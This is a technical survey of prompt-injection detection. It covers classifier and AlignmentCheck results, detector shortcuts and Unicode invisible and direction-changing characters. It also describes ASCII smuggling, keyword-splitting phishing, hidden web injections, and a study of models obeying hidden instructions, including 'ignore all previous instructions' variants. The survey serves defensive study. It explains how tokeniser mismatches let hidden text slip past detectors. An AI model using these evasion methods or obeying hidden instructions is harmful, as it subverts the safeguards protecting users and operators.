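Meta also uses Prompt Guard 2 as one part of a larger system. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) combines it with AlignmentCheck, which examines the agent's reasoning and actions rather than incoming text. AlignmentCheck gives a large language model the user's goal and the agent's reasoning and actions so far, and asks it whether the latest action still serves that goal.

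They tested both scanners on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out 97 office, banking and travel tasks while some tool results contain injections.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.63% | 47.73% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 7.53% | 47.01% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.89% | 43.09% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.68% |

Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck together cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%, a drop of over 90%, but most of that drop doesn't depend on the classifier. Prompt Guard 2 alone removed 57% of the successful attacks, and AlignmentCheck alone removed 84%. Adding the classifier to AlignmentCheck lowered the rate by only a further 1.1 percentage points. The classifier's advantage is that it hardly affected the number of completed tasks, whereas AlignmentCheck reduced that number by about a tenth and needs a call to a large model for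 each action.

Chennabasappa and colleagues ran the scanners on published recordings of ten models on the benchmark, not on live agents. They counted a successful attack as stopped if a scanner flagged any part of its recording. Because the attacks were already recorded, no attacker could rewrite one after a scanner caught it. All the attacks also used the same template, which presents the injected text as an important message. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that Prompt Guard 2 may not be enough against more varied attacks.

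A second comparison on AgentDojo set each classifier's threshold so that false alarms reduced the agent's performance by 3%. Prompt Guard 2 86M prevented 81.2% of attacks and the 22M version 78.4%, compared with 22.2% for a popular open detector from ProtectAI. The 57% above comes from a stricter setting, at which the agents' performance fell by only 1.5%.

### What a classifier learns from its examples

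The main advantage of classifiers over rules is that they are trained on harmless text as well as attacks. Someone who adds "ignore previous instructions" to a phrase list usually has no figures for how often it appears in harmless text. A classifier can combine many signals that are too weak to justify a rule, and it can give a suspicious word less weight when the words around it are ordinary. An encoder can also generalise to synonyms, new word orders and other languages. Meta evaluated Prompt Guard 2 in eight languages, including English and Thai, without a separate phrase list for any of them.

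The labels, however, record only whether a text is an injection, not why. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) argues that training on two labels never represents malicious intent, so a model can do well in training by using any feature that predicts the label. In injection datasets, the same phrases recur and the attack often comes near the end of the prompt, so a classifier can use either feature as a shortcut. Unless the data also include harmless texts with these features, training does not penalise the classifier for relying on them. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) adds a third shortcut, subject matter. Tasks such as authenticating a user appear more often in attack examples, so the model learns to treat security topics as suspicious. Both papers study language models trained to resist injections rather than separate detectors, but a detector trained on the same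 kind of labels faces the same problem.

Liu found that PIGuard, a DeBERTa classifier from 2025, gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a tool result that only confirmed a password update. It also flagged 20.0% of a set of harmless tool results. When Liu removed the field names (labels such as "message" that structure the data) and left the values, this false positive rate fell to 6.7%, while the detection rate barely changed. The field names contained no instructions, so the classifier had been reacting to the format.

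A larger network does not necessarily flag fewer harmless prompts. Shire and Kim trained a linear TF-IDF classifier and two encoders on the same 27,093 texts, then tried every threshold on harmless security prompts from public sources. At its most favourable threshold, the linear classifier still flagged 24.1% of them, compared with 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT, a smaller encoder. Shire and Kim's interpretation is that the cause lies in the features the classifiers learned. The encoders' knowledge of language made little difference on these prompts, which resemble attacks in vocabulary but not in purpose.

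### Detectors released in 2026

The newer detectors mostly keep the encoder design but change its input. Earlier classifiers were trained largely on prompts like those users type into a chat box, whereas several 2026 models are designed for the records, lists and confirmations that an agent's tools return. Liu compared four of these models with older detectors on tool results from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for a shop and an airline. The detection rates below are at a 1% false positive rate.

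| Detector | Parameters | How it differs | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 308M | training data include documents and tool results with planted instructions | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 308M | built for untrusted content that reaches agents | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Sheltron | 68M | input includes labels for role and source | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Prismor | 1.5B | small text-generating model, fine-tuned on injection prompts | 72.2% | 15.2% |
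| Prompt Guard 2 86M (2025) | 279M | flags explicit overrides only | 69.4% | 57.9% |

Horizon-Labs gives the best evidence that training on the right kind of input matters. Its developers publish the script that assembles its training data. Liu searched the five relevant sources for exact copies of the two tests' attack texts and found none, though this search would have missed altered copies. Wolf Defender's result on AgentDojo is harder to interpret because its training data aren't public and its developers had already evaluated it on attacks derived from AgentDojo.

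PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results that contained one of those 53 instructions and 55.8% of those that contained one of the nine it had not been trained on. Training on the exact words of an instruction therefore did not help PIGuard detect it inside a tool result.

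Sheltron's source labels address a weakness of detectors that receive only text. At the default threshold, Sheltron flagged 28.6% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results when the application labelled their source as "other", but only 10.6% when it labelled them as tool results. On τ-bench, the same change cut false alarms from 85.6% to 4.4%. Liu also tried giving Sheltron the user's request, through an input its developers don't document for that purpose, and its detection rate on AgentDojo dropped to 9.0%. Supplying the missing context evidently isn't enough if the classifier wasn't trained to use it.

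*Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026) describes a DeBERTa classifier with 22 labels, whereas Meta reduced its labels to two. The 22 labels are: harmless, nine types of prompt injection, general harm, and eleven categories for financial regulation. An operator could use the extra labels to treat different types of injection differently. Addagada, the classifier's developer and the paper's only author, reports no false positives on 208 harmless agent prompts. The sample is small, and a true false-positive rate of about 1.4% would still produce this result one time in twenty.

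Some teams prompt a general language model to detect injections instead of using a specialised classifier. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests sixteen models this way on 18,350 web pages, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and compares their accuracy with the delay and cost per page. Liu tried the same approach with two much smaller models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and gave them the user's request along with each tool result. These models caught 54% to 78% of the injections at a 1% false positive rate, fewer than the best dedicated detectors, which are a small fraction of their size. But Liu asked them only whether the text was an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested, and didn't test other wordings or larger models.

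## Invisible and direction-changing characters

Rules and classifiers work on stored text, which can contain any of the several hundred Unicode characters that normally show nothing on a screen. Almost all of these characters exist because a script or an emoji needs them to display properly. They cause trouble for a detector because a single one can split a keyword, a run of them can carry text that people don't see, and some can make a screen show text in a different order from how it is stored.

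### What the characters are for

| Family | Code points | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | U+200B | shows where a line may break in scripts without spaces, such as Thai and Khmer |
| Zero-width non-joiner and joiner | U+200C, U+200D | separate or connect letters in Persian and Indic scripts; the joiner also combines emoji |
| Word joiner | U+2060 (in older texts, U+FEFF) | prevents a line break |
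| Soft hyphen | U+00AD | shows where a long word may break |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00–U+FE0F, U+E0100–U+E01EF | choose between versions of a character |
| Tag characters | within U+E0000–U+E007F | spell out the region in three flag emoji |
| Directional marks | U+200E, U+200F, U+061C | put punctuation on the correct side in Arabic and Hebrew |
| Embeddings | U+202A, U+202B (closed by U+202C) | set a direction for a quotation or phrase |
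| Overrides | U+202D, U+202E (closed by U+202C) | force every character to run in one direction |
| Isolates | U+2066–U+2068 (closed by U+2069) | set a direction for a phrase without affecting the text around it |

Thai and Khmer put no spaces between words, so layout software needs another way to tell where a line may end. The zero-width space marks these places. Its name is slightly misleading because software that stretches lines to fill a column may add some room there, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*.

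The joiner and non-joiner affect how neighbouring letters connect. Persian uses the Arabic script, in which most letters join up. Many Persian verb forms begin with the prefix "mi-", and writers put a non-joiner after it so that the prefix stands slightly apart but still belongs to the same word. In many Indic scripts, two consonants with no vowel between them merge into one shape. The non-joiner prevents this, and the joiner can produce a partly merged form. The joiner also combines separate emoji into one, so a woman followed by a joiner and a laptop appears as a woman at a computer.

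An invisible character by itself is weak evidence of an attack, because ordinary text contains them too. A soft hyphen is invisible unless a line breaks there, in which case most programs show a hyphen, and a long word on a web page can contain several. Other invisible characters get into text by accident. U+FEFF often appears at the start of a file to identify its encoding, and a program that joins two such files without removing the second U+FEFF leaves it in the middle of the text.

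A variation selector follows another character and specifies which version of it to display. There are 256 in the two ranges in the table, plus a few for Mongolian. A draft revision of the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Emoji* (2026) defines the two most familiar, U+FE0F for requesting the colourful emoji version of a symbol and U+FE0E for requesting the plain text version. Others specify different forms of Chinese characters. A selector changes the display only in combinations on three official lists. Adding one after any letter of "funding" changes nothing on the screen, but the selector is still part of the stored text.

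#### Tag characters and their status

The tag block contains an invisible copy of every printable ASCII character (the basic English letters, digits and punctuation) and two special characters. Its original purpose was to label the language of a passage in plain text. This turned out to be complicated and unnecessary, and the Unicode Consortium deprecated the tag characters in version 5.1.

Of the 97 tag characters, only U+E0001, the old language tag, is still marked as deprecated in the code chart in the Unicode Consortium's *Tags* (2024). Unicode 8.0 restored all but two of the characters, and version 9.0 restored U+E007F, which ends a tag sequence.

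The Unicode Consortium restored tag characters for use in emoji. Most national flag emoji use two special letters to spell a country code, but the relevant international standard lists the United Kingdom as a single country, as Emojipedia's *Emoji Flags Approved For England, Scotland, Wales* explains. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales therefore needed longer codes, which tag characters can spell invisibly. A 2016 proposal to the Consortium requested only these three flags, noting that Northern Ireland's flag has had no official status since 1972.

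The Welsh flag emoji consists of seven code points. The first is U+1F3F4, a black flag. Then come U+E0067, U+E0062, U+E0077, U+E006C and U+E0073, the tag versions of g, b, w, l and s, and finally U+E007F. A phone that doesn't support the sequence will usually show a plain black flag instead of the Welsh one. A program that deletes every tag character turns the English, Scottish and Welsh flags into black flags.

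#### Directional controls

Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, but numbers and English words inside them run from left to right. Software can usually work out the order from the letters, but punctuation has no direction of its own. If a Hebrew sentence ends with the name of the programming language C++, the plus signs may appear on the wrong side of the C. A left-to-right mark after the plus signs fixes this, because the software treats the mark as an invisible English letter.

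Embeddings and isolates do the same for longer passages. The Unicode Consortium (2025) recommends isolates for new documents because embeddings often disturb the order of the text around them. Overrides are much stronger because they make the software ignore each character's natural direction, which can be useful for a part number that mixes English letters, digits and Hebrew letters. For security reasons, the Consortium advises writers to avoid overrides wherever possible, and it keeps this advice in its text for version 18.0 (Unicode Consortium, 2026).

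### How one character splits a keyword

In the earlier example, "funding" was stored as f, u, n, U+E0020, d, i, n, g, where U+E0020 is a tag character.

The regular expression `fund(s|ing)` can't match this string. The program moves from state 0 to state 3 on the letters f, u and n, but the next character is U+E0020 instead of "d", so the attempt fails. No later starting point works either, because the text contains no other "f". An Aho–Corasick search fails at the same place. A zero-width space or a soft hyphen would have the same effect as the tag character, since the program only compares numbers. Boucher and Anderson's *Trojan Source* mentions the zero-width space as a simple way to make identical-looking strings compare as different.

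A fuzzy matcher does better in this case. All seven letters of "funding" still match, and the two strings have 7 + 8 = 15 characters, so their similarity is 2 × 7 / 15, or 0.93. That is above the PyPI package's threshold of 0.88. But each further inserted character lowers the similarity, and a threshold low enough to allow several would also accept many unrelated words.

Handling invisible characters once, before any rule runs, is simpler than rewriting every rule to allow them between letters. The rewritten rules would be long and hard to check, and the operator would have to update all of them whenever the list of characters changed.

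In its standard, the Unicode Consortium similarly recommends that programs that search text or check spelling should normally filter out joiners and similar format characters before looking for matches. It gives the same advice for directional controls, which should not affect whether two texts count as equal. But most programming languages compare raw code points by default, so a simple keyword search is vulnerable unless the developer adds the filter.

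The Consortium makes an exception for some scripts, especially Indic ones, in which the joiner and non-joiner can be part of the correct spelling. A program that ignores them everywhere may treat two words as the same when a reader would not. This has little effect on a detector that searches for English phrases. It matters more for a detector with phrase lists in languages that use those scripts, and for any program that passes the filtered text on to a user.

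### Text that people don't see

When a whole message consists of invisible characters, the reader sees nothing at all.

The Welsh flag emoji is a harmless example of hidden text. Everyone who sends it also sends the letters "gbwls" as invisible tag characters. The Unicode Consortium writes that tag characters "can express only tag values and never textual content itself". This describes how programs should interpret them, but the encoding doesn't enforce it. A sender can spell out words in tag characters, and a screen will normally show nothing, because the characters are default-ignorable, which means they should be invisible wherever a system doesn't support them.

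Keyword rules miss words written in tag characters, even when the words are spelled out in full. The tag version of "f" is U+E0066, but a rule for "funding" looks for the ordinary "f", U+0066, so it doesn't match. The rule can find the hidden word only if an earlier step converts the tag characters to ordinary letters.

Other invisible characters don't correspond to letters, but they can still carry information if the sender and receiver share a code, as dots and dashes do in Morse. To read such a message, a model would have to have learned the code or be able to infer it, whereas tag characters correspond to the alphabet in a fixed, public way. Whether a particular model reads either kind as text has to be tested.

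Suspicious tag characters are easy to detect. The standard currently allows them only in emoji sequences, which begin with an emoji and end with U+E007F. A detector can therefore flag a run of them without an emoji in front, or the single U+E0020 that Microsoft found in phishing emails, with little risk of flagging legitimate text. It can't apply the same test to joiners, variation selectors or soft hyphens, which are common in legitimate messages.

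### Displayed order and stored order

Computers store Arabic and Hebrew, like English, in the order people read and type them. The first letter of a Hebrew sentence comes first in the file, although it appears at the right-hand end of the line. Software calculates the displayed order using a set of rules called the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm.

The algorithm has four phases:

1. It divides the text into paragraphs and treats each one separately.
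2. It looks up the direction of every character. English letters run left to right, Hebrew letters run right to left, and spaces have no direction of their own.
3. It gives every character a level. Even levels run left to right and odd levels run right to left.
4. On each line, it reverses the runs with the highest level first, then works down to level 1.

The Unicode Consortium illustrates this with an example in which capitals stand for right-to-left letters. The stored text is "car is THE CAR in arabic". The algorithm assigns level 0 to the lower-case words and level 1 to "THE CAR", then reverses the level 1 text, so the screen shows "car is RAC EHT in arabic". A person who reads the capitals from right to left sees "THE CAR".

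Level 2 is for left-to-right text inside right-to-left text, such as an English name in an Arabic quotation. The algorithm reverses the name twice, first with the other text at level 2 and then with everything at level 1 or above, so the name still reads left to right.

A right-to-left override, U+202E, changes the second phase by making the algorithm treat every later character as a right-to-left letter until a closing control or the end of the paragraph.

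| Stored text | Level of the letters | Displayed text |
|---|---|---|
| funding | 0 | funding |
| U+202E, then funding | 1 | gnidnuf |

In the second row, a keyword rule still finds "funding" because the seven letters are stored next to each other in their normal order, but the reader sees nonsense. If the letters are stored backwards, the reader can see "funding" while the rule finds nothing.

Isolates can move whole blocks of text past one another while leaving each block readable, which is more deceptive than reversing letters because the result can look like a normal sentence. Reversing ordinary English letters takes an override, because inside an isolate they keep their own direction and end up at level 2. Boucher and Anderson's example, in which a right-to-left isolate makes "a b c" appear as "c b a", therefore isn't quite right for these letters.

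Directional controls change only how text is displayed. Keyword rules, tokenisers and models all process the stored order, so an override can't by itself hide an intact phrase from a detector, although a control in the middle of a keyword splits it like any other invisible character. An override can mislead a person who checks a document before giving it to an assistant, because the text they approve on screen may differ from what the assistant receives. A filter that processes an image of the message, as Microsoft's can, has the same weakness, since the image shows the displayed order.

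#### Trojan Source

Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge drew wide attention to this problem in 2021 with an attack on computer programs. A programmer reviewing code on a screen reads it in displayed order, while the compiler, which turns the code into a running program, processes it in stored order. Directional controls in the right places can make the displayed code differ in meaning from the code that is compiled.

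Most programming languages reject stray control characters in code but accept almost any character inside comments (notes that the compiler ignores) and quoted text, so Boucher and Anderson put the controls there. In one of their examples, a check that lets only administrators continue looks like normal code on the screen, but in the stored file it is all inside a comment, so the compiler ignores it and everyone gets through. They produced working examples in twelve languages, including C, Java and Python. They also found that the controls survive copying and pasting in most modern browsers, editors and operating systems, so a programmer can bring them into a project without knowing.

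Boucher and Anderson cite earlier malware that used overrides to disguise file names in emails, so that a program looked like a harmless document. A later Unicode Consortium document notes that the standard has defined the behaviour of these controls since its first version in 1991, and that several of the Consortium's reports had long described how people could misuse them. Using the controls against source code was new in 2021, and so was the reaction. The Rust compiler began to reject code containing them by default, the GCC compiler gained a warning, and GitHub started to show a notice on affected files. The Consortium later wrote guidance for programming tools, *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024).

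On the Trojan Source website, Boucher and Anderson recommend that compilers raise an error or a warning for directional controls that are opened but never closed in a comment or quoted text, and that editors make the controls visible. Strict rules suit source code because most files need no directional controls, but an email filter that blocked every message containing one would block some ordinary mail in Arabic and Hebrew. Overrides are a better target for filters than marks or isolates, because the Unicode standard discourages their use.

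### Why trained classifiers are affected

Splitting a keyword with an invisible character can also affect a trained classifier, even though the classifier doesn't search for fixed strings. It has to divide the text into units before it can score them, and the invisible character changes those units.

In the linear classifier from the earlier worked example, "funding" had a weight of −0.22. If the word splitter divides the word at the tag character, the classifier gets "fun" and "ding", neither of which occurred in the training texts. If the program instead discards any word that contains something other than letters, the classifier gets nothing. Either way, the weight no longer applies. The classifier's score is a plain sum, not a probability, and "funding" contributed 0.29 × −0.22 = −0.06 to it. Without that contribution, the score of "Ignore the instructions above about funding" rises from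 0.85 to 0.91. When the same thing happens to a word that counts as evidence of an injection, the score falls.

An encoder has a similar problem with tokens. Instead of the usual token or tokens for "funding", it may get "fun", one or more rare tokens, and "ding". "Fun" has associations unrelated to money. The rare tokens hardly occurred in training, so their representations carry little useful information.

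An encoder also uses the surrounding words, so one broken word in a long and otherwise obvious injection may hardly change the score. Several broken words will generally change it more. Developers could include broken words in the training data so that the classifier learns to recognise them, but it might then learn to treat any invisible character as suspicious. That would penalise Persian text and joined emoji unless the data also contained plenty of harmless examples.

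When Hackett, Birch and colleagues tested six detectors in April 2025, changes to individual characters often defeated detection, although the detectors differed widely.

### What different tokenisers do with them

Part of that variation may come from the tokenisers, because some clean the text before splitting it and others do not. Three common designs give quite different results.

BERT is Google's encoder from 2018, and many small classifiers descend from it. The tokeniser code that Google published with BERT deletes control and format characters in a cleaning step. Unicode's format category includes the zero-width space, joiner and non-joiner, the soft hyphen, the tag characters and all the directional controls. If any of these is inserted into "funding", the tokeniser removes it and restores the original word.

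Variation selectors are in the same category as accents and other combining marks, so this step keeps them. Versions of BERT that ignore capitalisation also strip accents, which removes the selectors. Case-sensitive versions don't strip accents, so if their vocabulary has no entry for the selector, they replace the entire word with a single token that stands for anything unknown.

SentencePiece, another Google tokeniser, is common in multilingual models. By default it first rewrites the text with a variant of NFKC (one of Unicode's four standard normalisation forms) that has some extra rules for spaces. One of these turns a zero-width space into an ordinary space, so "funding" with a zero-width space after the "n" in "fun" becomes "fun ding". Tag characters pass through unchanged. If they aren't in the vocabulary, SentencePiece replaces them with an unknown token or, if developers have switched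 on the byte fallback option, represents them as bytes. Developers can also switch off the rewriting.

Byte-level encoding, the method in OpenAI's tokenisers, normally does no cleaning, so no information is lost.

| Tokeniser | "funding" with a tag character inside | "funding" with a zero-width space inside | A hidden sentence in tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | funding | funding | deleted |
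| SentencePiece, default settings | "fun", unknown token, "ding" | "fun", "ding" | unknown token |
| SentencePiece with byte fallback | "fun", four bytes, "ding" | "fun", "ding" | kept as bytes |
| Byte-level encoding | the letters, with four extra bytes | the letters, with three extra bytes | kept as bytes |

The table is slightly simplified. Each tokeniser may split "fun" and "ding" into smaller pieces, and a byte-level tokeniser may merge some of the extra bytes into one token.

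A detector and the model it protects usually come from different developers, so they can be in different rows. If the detector uses BERT's tokeniser and the model uses byte-level encoding, the combination works well for a split keyword. The detector gets the whole word "funding" and can score it normally, regardless of how the model interprets the broken version.

The same combination fails completely when a sentence is hidden. BERT's tokeniser deletes the hidden sentence before the classifier runs, so the classifier scores only the visible text, perhaps correctly. The model then receives the original message with the hidden sentence intact. Better training wouldn't help, because messages that differ only in their hidden text are identical by the time they reach the classifier.

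By default, SentencePiece merges neighbouring unknown characters into one unknown token, so the detector receives a trace of the hidden text but not its content. A hidden sentence of a hundred characters can look the same as a single rare symbol. A classifier could learn that unknown tokens are suspicious, but they also occur in harmless text with unusual symbols.

The mismatch can also help the attacker when nothing is hidden from the reader. The detector may receive "fun", an unknown token and "ding", while a much larger model with byte-level encoding receives both halves of the word in an otherwise clear sentence and interprets them correctly. Large models handle many misspellings, and small classifiers are generally worse at this.

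The name of a detector's base model doesn't always identify its tokeniser. The first version of Microsoft's DeBERTa used a byte-level vocabulary, while the third uses SentencePiece, so two detectors described as DeBERTa classifiers can tokenise the same message differently. DistilBERT, the smaller encoder in Shire and Kim's comparison, uses BERT's tokeniser. Prompt Guard 2 uses a tokeniser modified by Meta.

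An operator can check this by running "funding" through both tokenisers, with and without an invisible character. If the results differ, cleaning the text only inside the detector isn't enough, because the model still receives the original. The detector's score applies to the model's input only if both receive the same cleaned text.

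## How hidden characters have been used, and how models respond

Attackers use invisible characters either to hide an instruction from people or to break up a word that a filter searches for. Security researchers have demonstrated hidden instructions many times since 2024. But when Microsoft searched email for hidden instructions, it found a phishing campaign of over a million messages a day that used invisible characters only to break up words.

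### Demonstrations since 2024

In January 2024, Riley Goodside showed that ChatGPT could follow an instruction written in tag characters and hidden in ordinary-looking text. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* describes the test, in which the instruction made ChatGPT create an image. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, then built a tool for writing and decoding such text, and the technique became known as ASCII smuggling.

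Rehberger later found the problem in products. Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* describes a coding assistant that followed instructions its user couldn't see in files and tool results. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* applies the technique to skills, which are text files that give an agent a new ability. Rehberger added hidden instructions to a real OpenAI skill that a person reviewing the file would not have noticed.

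Some uses are well-intentioned. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) proposes that teachers put tag characters in an assignment brief to catch students who paste the brief into a chatbot and hand in the answer.

Breaking up words with invisible characters is an older trick. Microsoft's *Trend spotting email techniques* (2021) describes several email campaigns that put them inside keywords in the subject line or body.

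### The campaign that split "funding"

Microsoft found the 2026 campaign by accident. As Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026) explain in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, the company had written a signature (a pattern rule for searching email) to find hidden instructions for AI assistants. The first version matched every message with a code point between U+E0000 and U+E007F. This included harmless messages with the flag of England, Scotland or Wales, because those emoji consist mostly of tag characters. After the team excluded the flags, most of the remaining matches were still harmless and came from email security gateways, mailbox providers, and researchers who were forwarding or testing messages with tag characters.

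The signature matched about 21,000 messages on Sunday 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million on Monday. The numbers stayed high on weekdays for about three months and fell almost to zero every weekend, which is typical of scheduled bulk mailings. Volume peaked at 2.37 million messages on 26 February. TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used* describes a conflict with a Microsoft chart that peaks on 11 February, but that chart covers only the period around the start of the campaign. Weekday volume had fallen by roughly 80% by late March, and little remained after 15 May.

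The team read a sample of the messages and found phishing emails that offered business loans and credit lines, with no instructions for an AI model. The emails had a single tag character, U+E0020, inside words such as "funding". About 96% of the matches came from throwaway domains with names made of financial words, and 148 of these domains were active on 9 February. The senders used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing service, so their messages came from servers with a good reputation.

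#### Did it get past the filters?

An exact search for "funding" fails on these emails, and the senders evidently meant to exploit this. Microsoft doesn't report how many messages got past a filter because of the tag character, but it does report that other layers of its defence, which didn't depend on finding tag characters, flagged over 99% of the messages. These layers check things like the reputation of the sender and the links, signs of brand impersonation, and similarity to known spam.

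TNW concludes that the evasion failed. That seems fair for Microsoft's filters as a whole, but a mail system that relies mainly on keywords lacks the other layers, and Microsoft's data only cover messages that its own product processed. Microsoft also doesn't say what happened to the messages that the other layers missed. Their number may not be negligible, since one per cent of the peak day's volume is almost 24,000 emails.

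Fortra, another security company, had documented the wider campaign in September 2025, before the tag characters appeared, and the campaign continued after the senders had mostly dropped them. This is weak evidence that the trick didn't help the senders much, since they may have stopped for other reasons, such as the characters making their emails easy to find. ActiveCampaign says its moderation system gives the same verdict with and without the invisible characters, and treats heavy use of them as suspicious.

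The unchanged signature became far more reliable overnight. Before 9 February most of its matches were harmless, and afterwards about 96% belonged to the campaign. Kochavi and Wolstencroft call the presence of tag characters a high-confidence signal, but its reliability depends on how much of the traffic is malicious at the time.

#### What follows for prompt injection

The campaign's emails contained no hidden instructions, so they provide no evidence about whether models obey them. The 99% figure also doesn't apply to a prompt injection detector. Many of the layers behind that figure check who sent a message and where its links lead, and a detector that scores only text lacks that information. A trusted colleague could also unknowingly forward a document that contains a hidden instruction.

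The search suggests that hidden instructions in tag characters were rare in email at the time, because it was designed to find them and Microsoft reports only harmless matches and phishing. However, the signature covered only the tag block, so it would have missed instructions encoded in zero-width characters or variation selectors.

### Hidden instructions on the web

Web pages offer simpler ways to hide text than Unicode does. The text can be white on a white background, too small to read, or covered by a picture. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) reports that website owners used white-on-white text to fool search engines 25 years ago, and that it has now turned up in a US court filing.

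Khodayari and colleagues studied 1.2 billion web addresses and found 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements such as paragraphs. They opened the pages in a browser to check whether a visitor could see the text. Some pages had changed or no longer loaded, but of the injections they could still check, 2,703 were hidden and 236 were visible. About 87% of all the injections they found were invisible to visitors, including those in headers, comments and other parts that a browser never draws.

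The most common ways of hiding text in page elements were:

| Method | Injections |
|---|---|
| Text colour too close to the background | 2,397 |
| Another element on top of the text | 1,860 |
| Position outside the visible part of the page | 1,802 |
| Extremely small text | 1,358 |
| An element at most one pixel wide or high | 851 |
| A setting that tells the browser not to show the element | 281 |

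Many injections used several methods at once, so the numbers add up to more than 2,703. The top figure probably also includes some readable text, because Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden if its contrast ratio was below 4.5, the usual minimum in accessibility guidelines. White text on white has a ratio of 1, but many people can read grey text with a ratio of 4.

The study gives no figure for invisible Unicode characters, but this isn't evidence that the technique is rare. The researchers searched for phrases, so they would have missed keywords split by invisible characters and sentences written in tag characters.

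Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, provides a rough upper limit. It sorted the injections in its own data by how attackers worded or disguised them:

| Technique | Share |
|---|---|
| Social engineering, such as a false claim of authority | 85.2% |
| Characters that imitate the end of a data structure | 7.0% |
| The same command in several languages | 2.1% |
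| A command split across several page elements | 1.8% |
| Garbled text | 1.8% |
| Everything else | 2.1% |

The last row groups invisible characters with look-alike letters, reversed text and encoded text. If each injection counts once, invisible characters were the main technique in at most about one in fifty of them. This limit is approximate because Unit 42 doesn't publish the number of injections or explain how it found them, and a company's scanners may miss well-hidden text.

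Unit 42's data also differ from Khodayari and colleagues' on how often attackers hide text. The most common delivery method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%, was plain visible text, sometimes in a page footer that few people read. Part of the difference is probably because about half of Khodayari and colleagues' injections were in servers' response headers, which Unit 42 doesn't list as a delivery method.

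One scam page in Unit 42's collection advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount and contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve it. Some put zero-width characters between letters, and one used a right-to-left override. Others used Cyrillic look-alikes, tiny text or transparent text. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack fooled an advertisement checker in actual use.

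White text on a white background, unlike a sentence in tag characters, is made of ordinary letters, so a phrase rule can match it if the application extracts that part of the page.

### Do models obey what people can't see?

A hidden instruction works only if the model can read it and then follows it. The blog Embrace The Red reports that SWE-1, a model for programming, seemed to notice the invisible characters but didn't interpret them as instructions. It lists Gemini, Claude and Grok as models that do interpret them that way.

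*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) is the most systematic test. Marcus Graves, an independent researcher, wrote 30 trivia questions and hid in each one an instruction to reply with a particular wrong answer. He encoded the instructions either in tag characters, with one per letter, or in a binary code made of two different zero-width characters, with eight characters per letter.

He also varied how much the model's system prompt revealed about the hidden text:

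- nothing
- which code points were present, and that they encoded a hidden instruction
- the complete rules for decoding it
- the complete rules, with a hidden instruction that also told the model to ignore all previous instructions

Each of the 30 questions had eight versions, one for each combination of two encodings and four levels, plus an ordinary version for comparison, making 270 cases. Graves gave these to five models, with and without a tool for running Python code, and ran each test at least three times, which produced 8,308 answers. He counted an answer as compliance only if it contained the hidden answer and not the correct one.

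| Model | Compliance without the code tool | Compliance with the code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

A later ranking in the paper has lower figures under "tools ON", apparently because it combines runs with and without the tool.

The code tool makes such a difference because the model can write a short program that converts the code points to ordinary letters, instead of having to work out the letters from unfamiliar tokens. Graves found such programs in the answers that complied.

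#### The effect of the hints

The table overstates the danger of hidden instructions for most applications, because its figures average all four levels, and at three of them the system prompt told the model about the hidden text. Without hints or the code tool, no model complied in more than 1.1% of cases. With the tool but no hints, the rates ranged from 0 to 11%. Rates were very high only with both hints and the tool, reaching 100% for Claude Opus 4 with tag characters.

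An attacker who controls only an email or a web page can't write in the system prompt. Graves accepts this and treats the results with hints as a measure of what models can do, not of how often they would obey without hints. He argues that some attackers can supply hints, for example if they control the description of a tool the agent uses. An attacker could also explain the code in the visible part of a document, though a reader or a detector might notice the explanation.

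The relevant figure is therefore 1.1% or less for an assistant that only summarises emails, and up to 11% for an agent that can run code. A rate of 11% is enough to matter if an attacker can send many messages. But these instructions only asked for a wrong answer to a trivia question, and models might refuse more often if a hidden instruction asked for something harmful.

Graves also compared the plain instructions with those that told the model to ignore previous instructions. With the more forceful wording, compliance fell from 32.0% to 23.9% for Claude Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 43.7% to 59.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. He suggests that this wording may have overridden Sonnet's safety training. A simpler possible explanation is that Sonnet had more help with decoding. The forceful instructions always came with the complete decoding rules, whereas the figures for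 plain instructions, judging by the paper's overall rates, also include cases with partial hints or none. For the other two models, the same imbalance means that the forceful wording probably reduced compliance by more than these figures show.

#### Differences between companies

GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions when it had the code tool and either of the first two kinds of hint, but almost none of the instructions in tag characters. GPT-4o-mini followed only 0.1% of the tag-character instructions. Claude Opus 4 followed instructions in tag characters more often than those in the zero-width code. Graves thinks the companies' tokenisers or training data may explain these differences.

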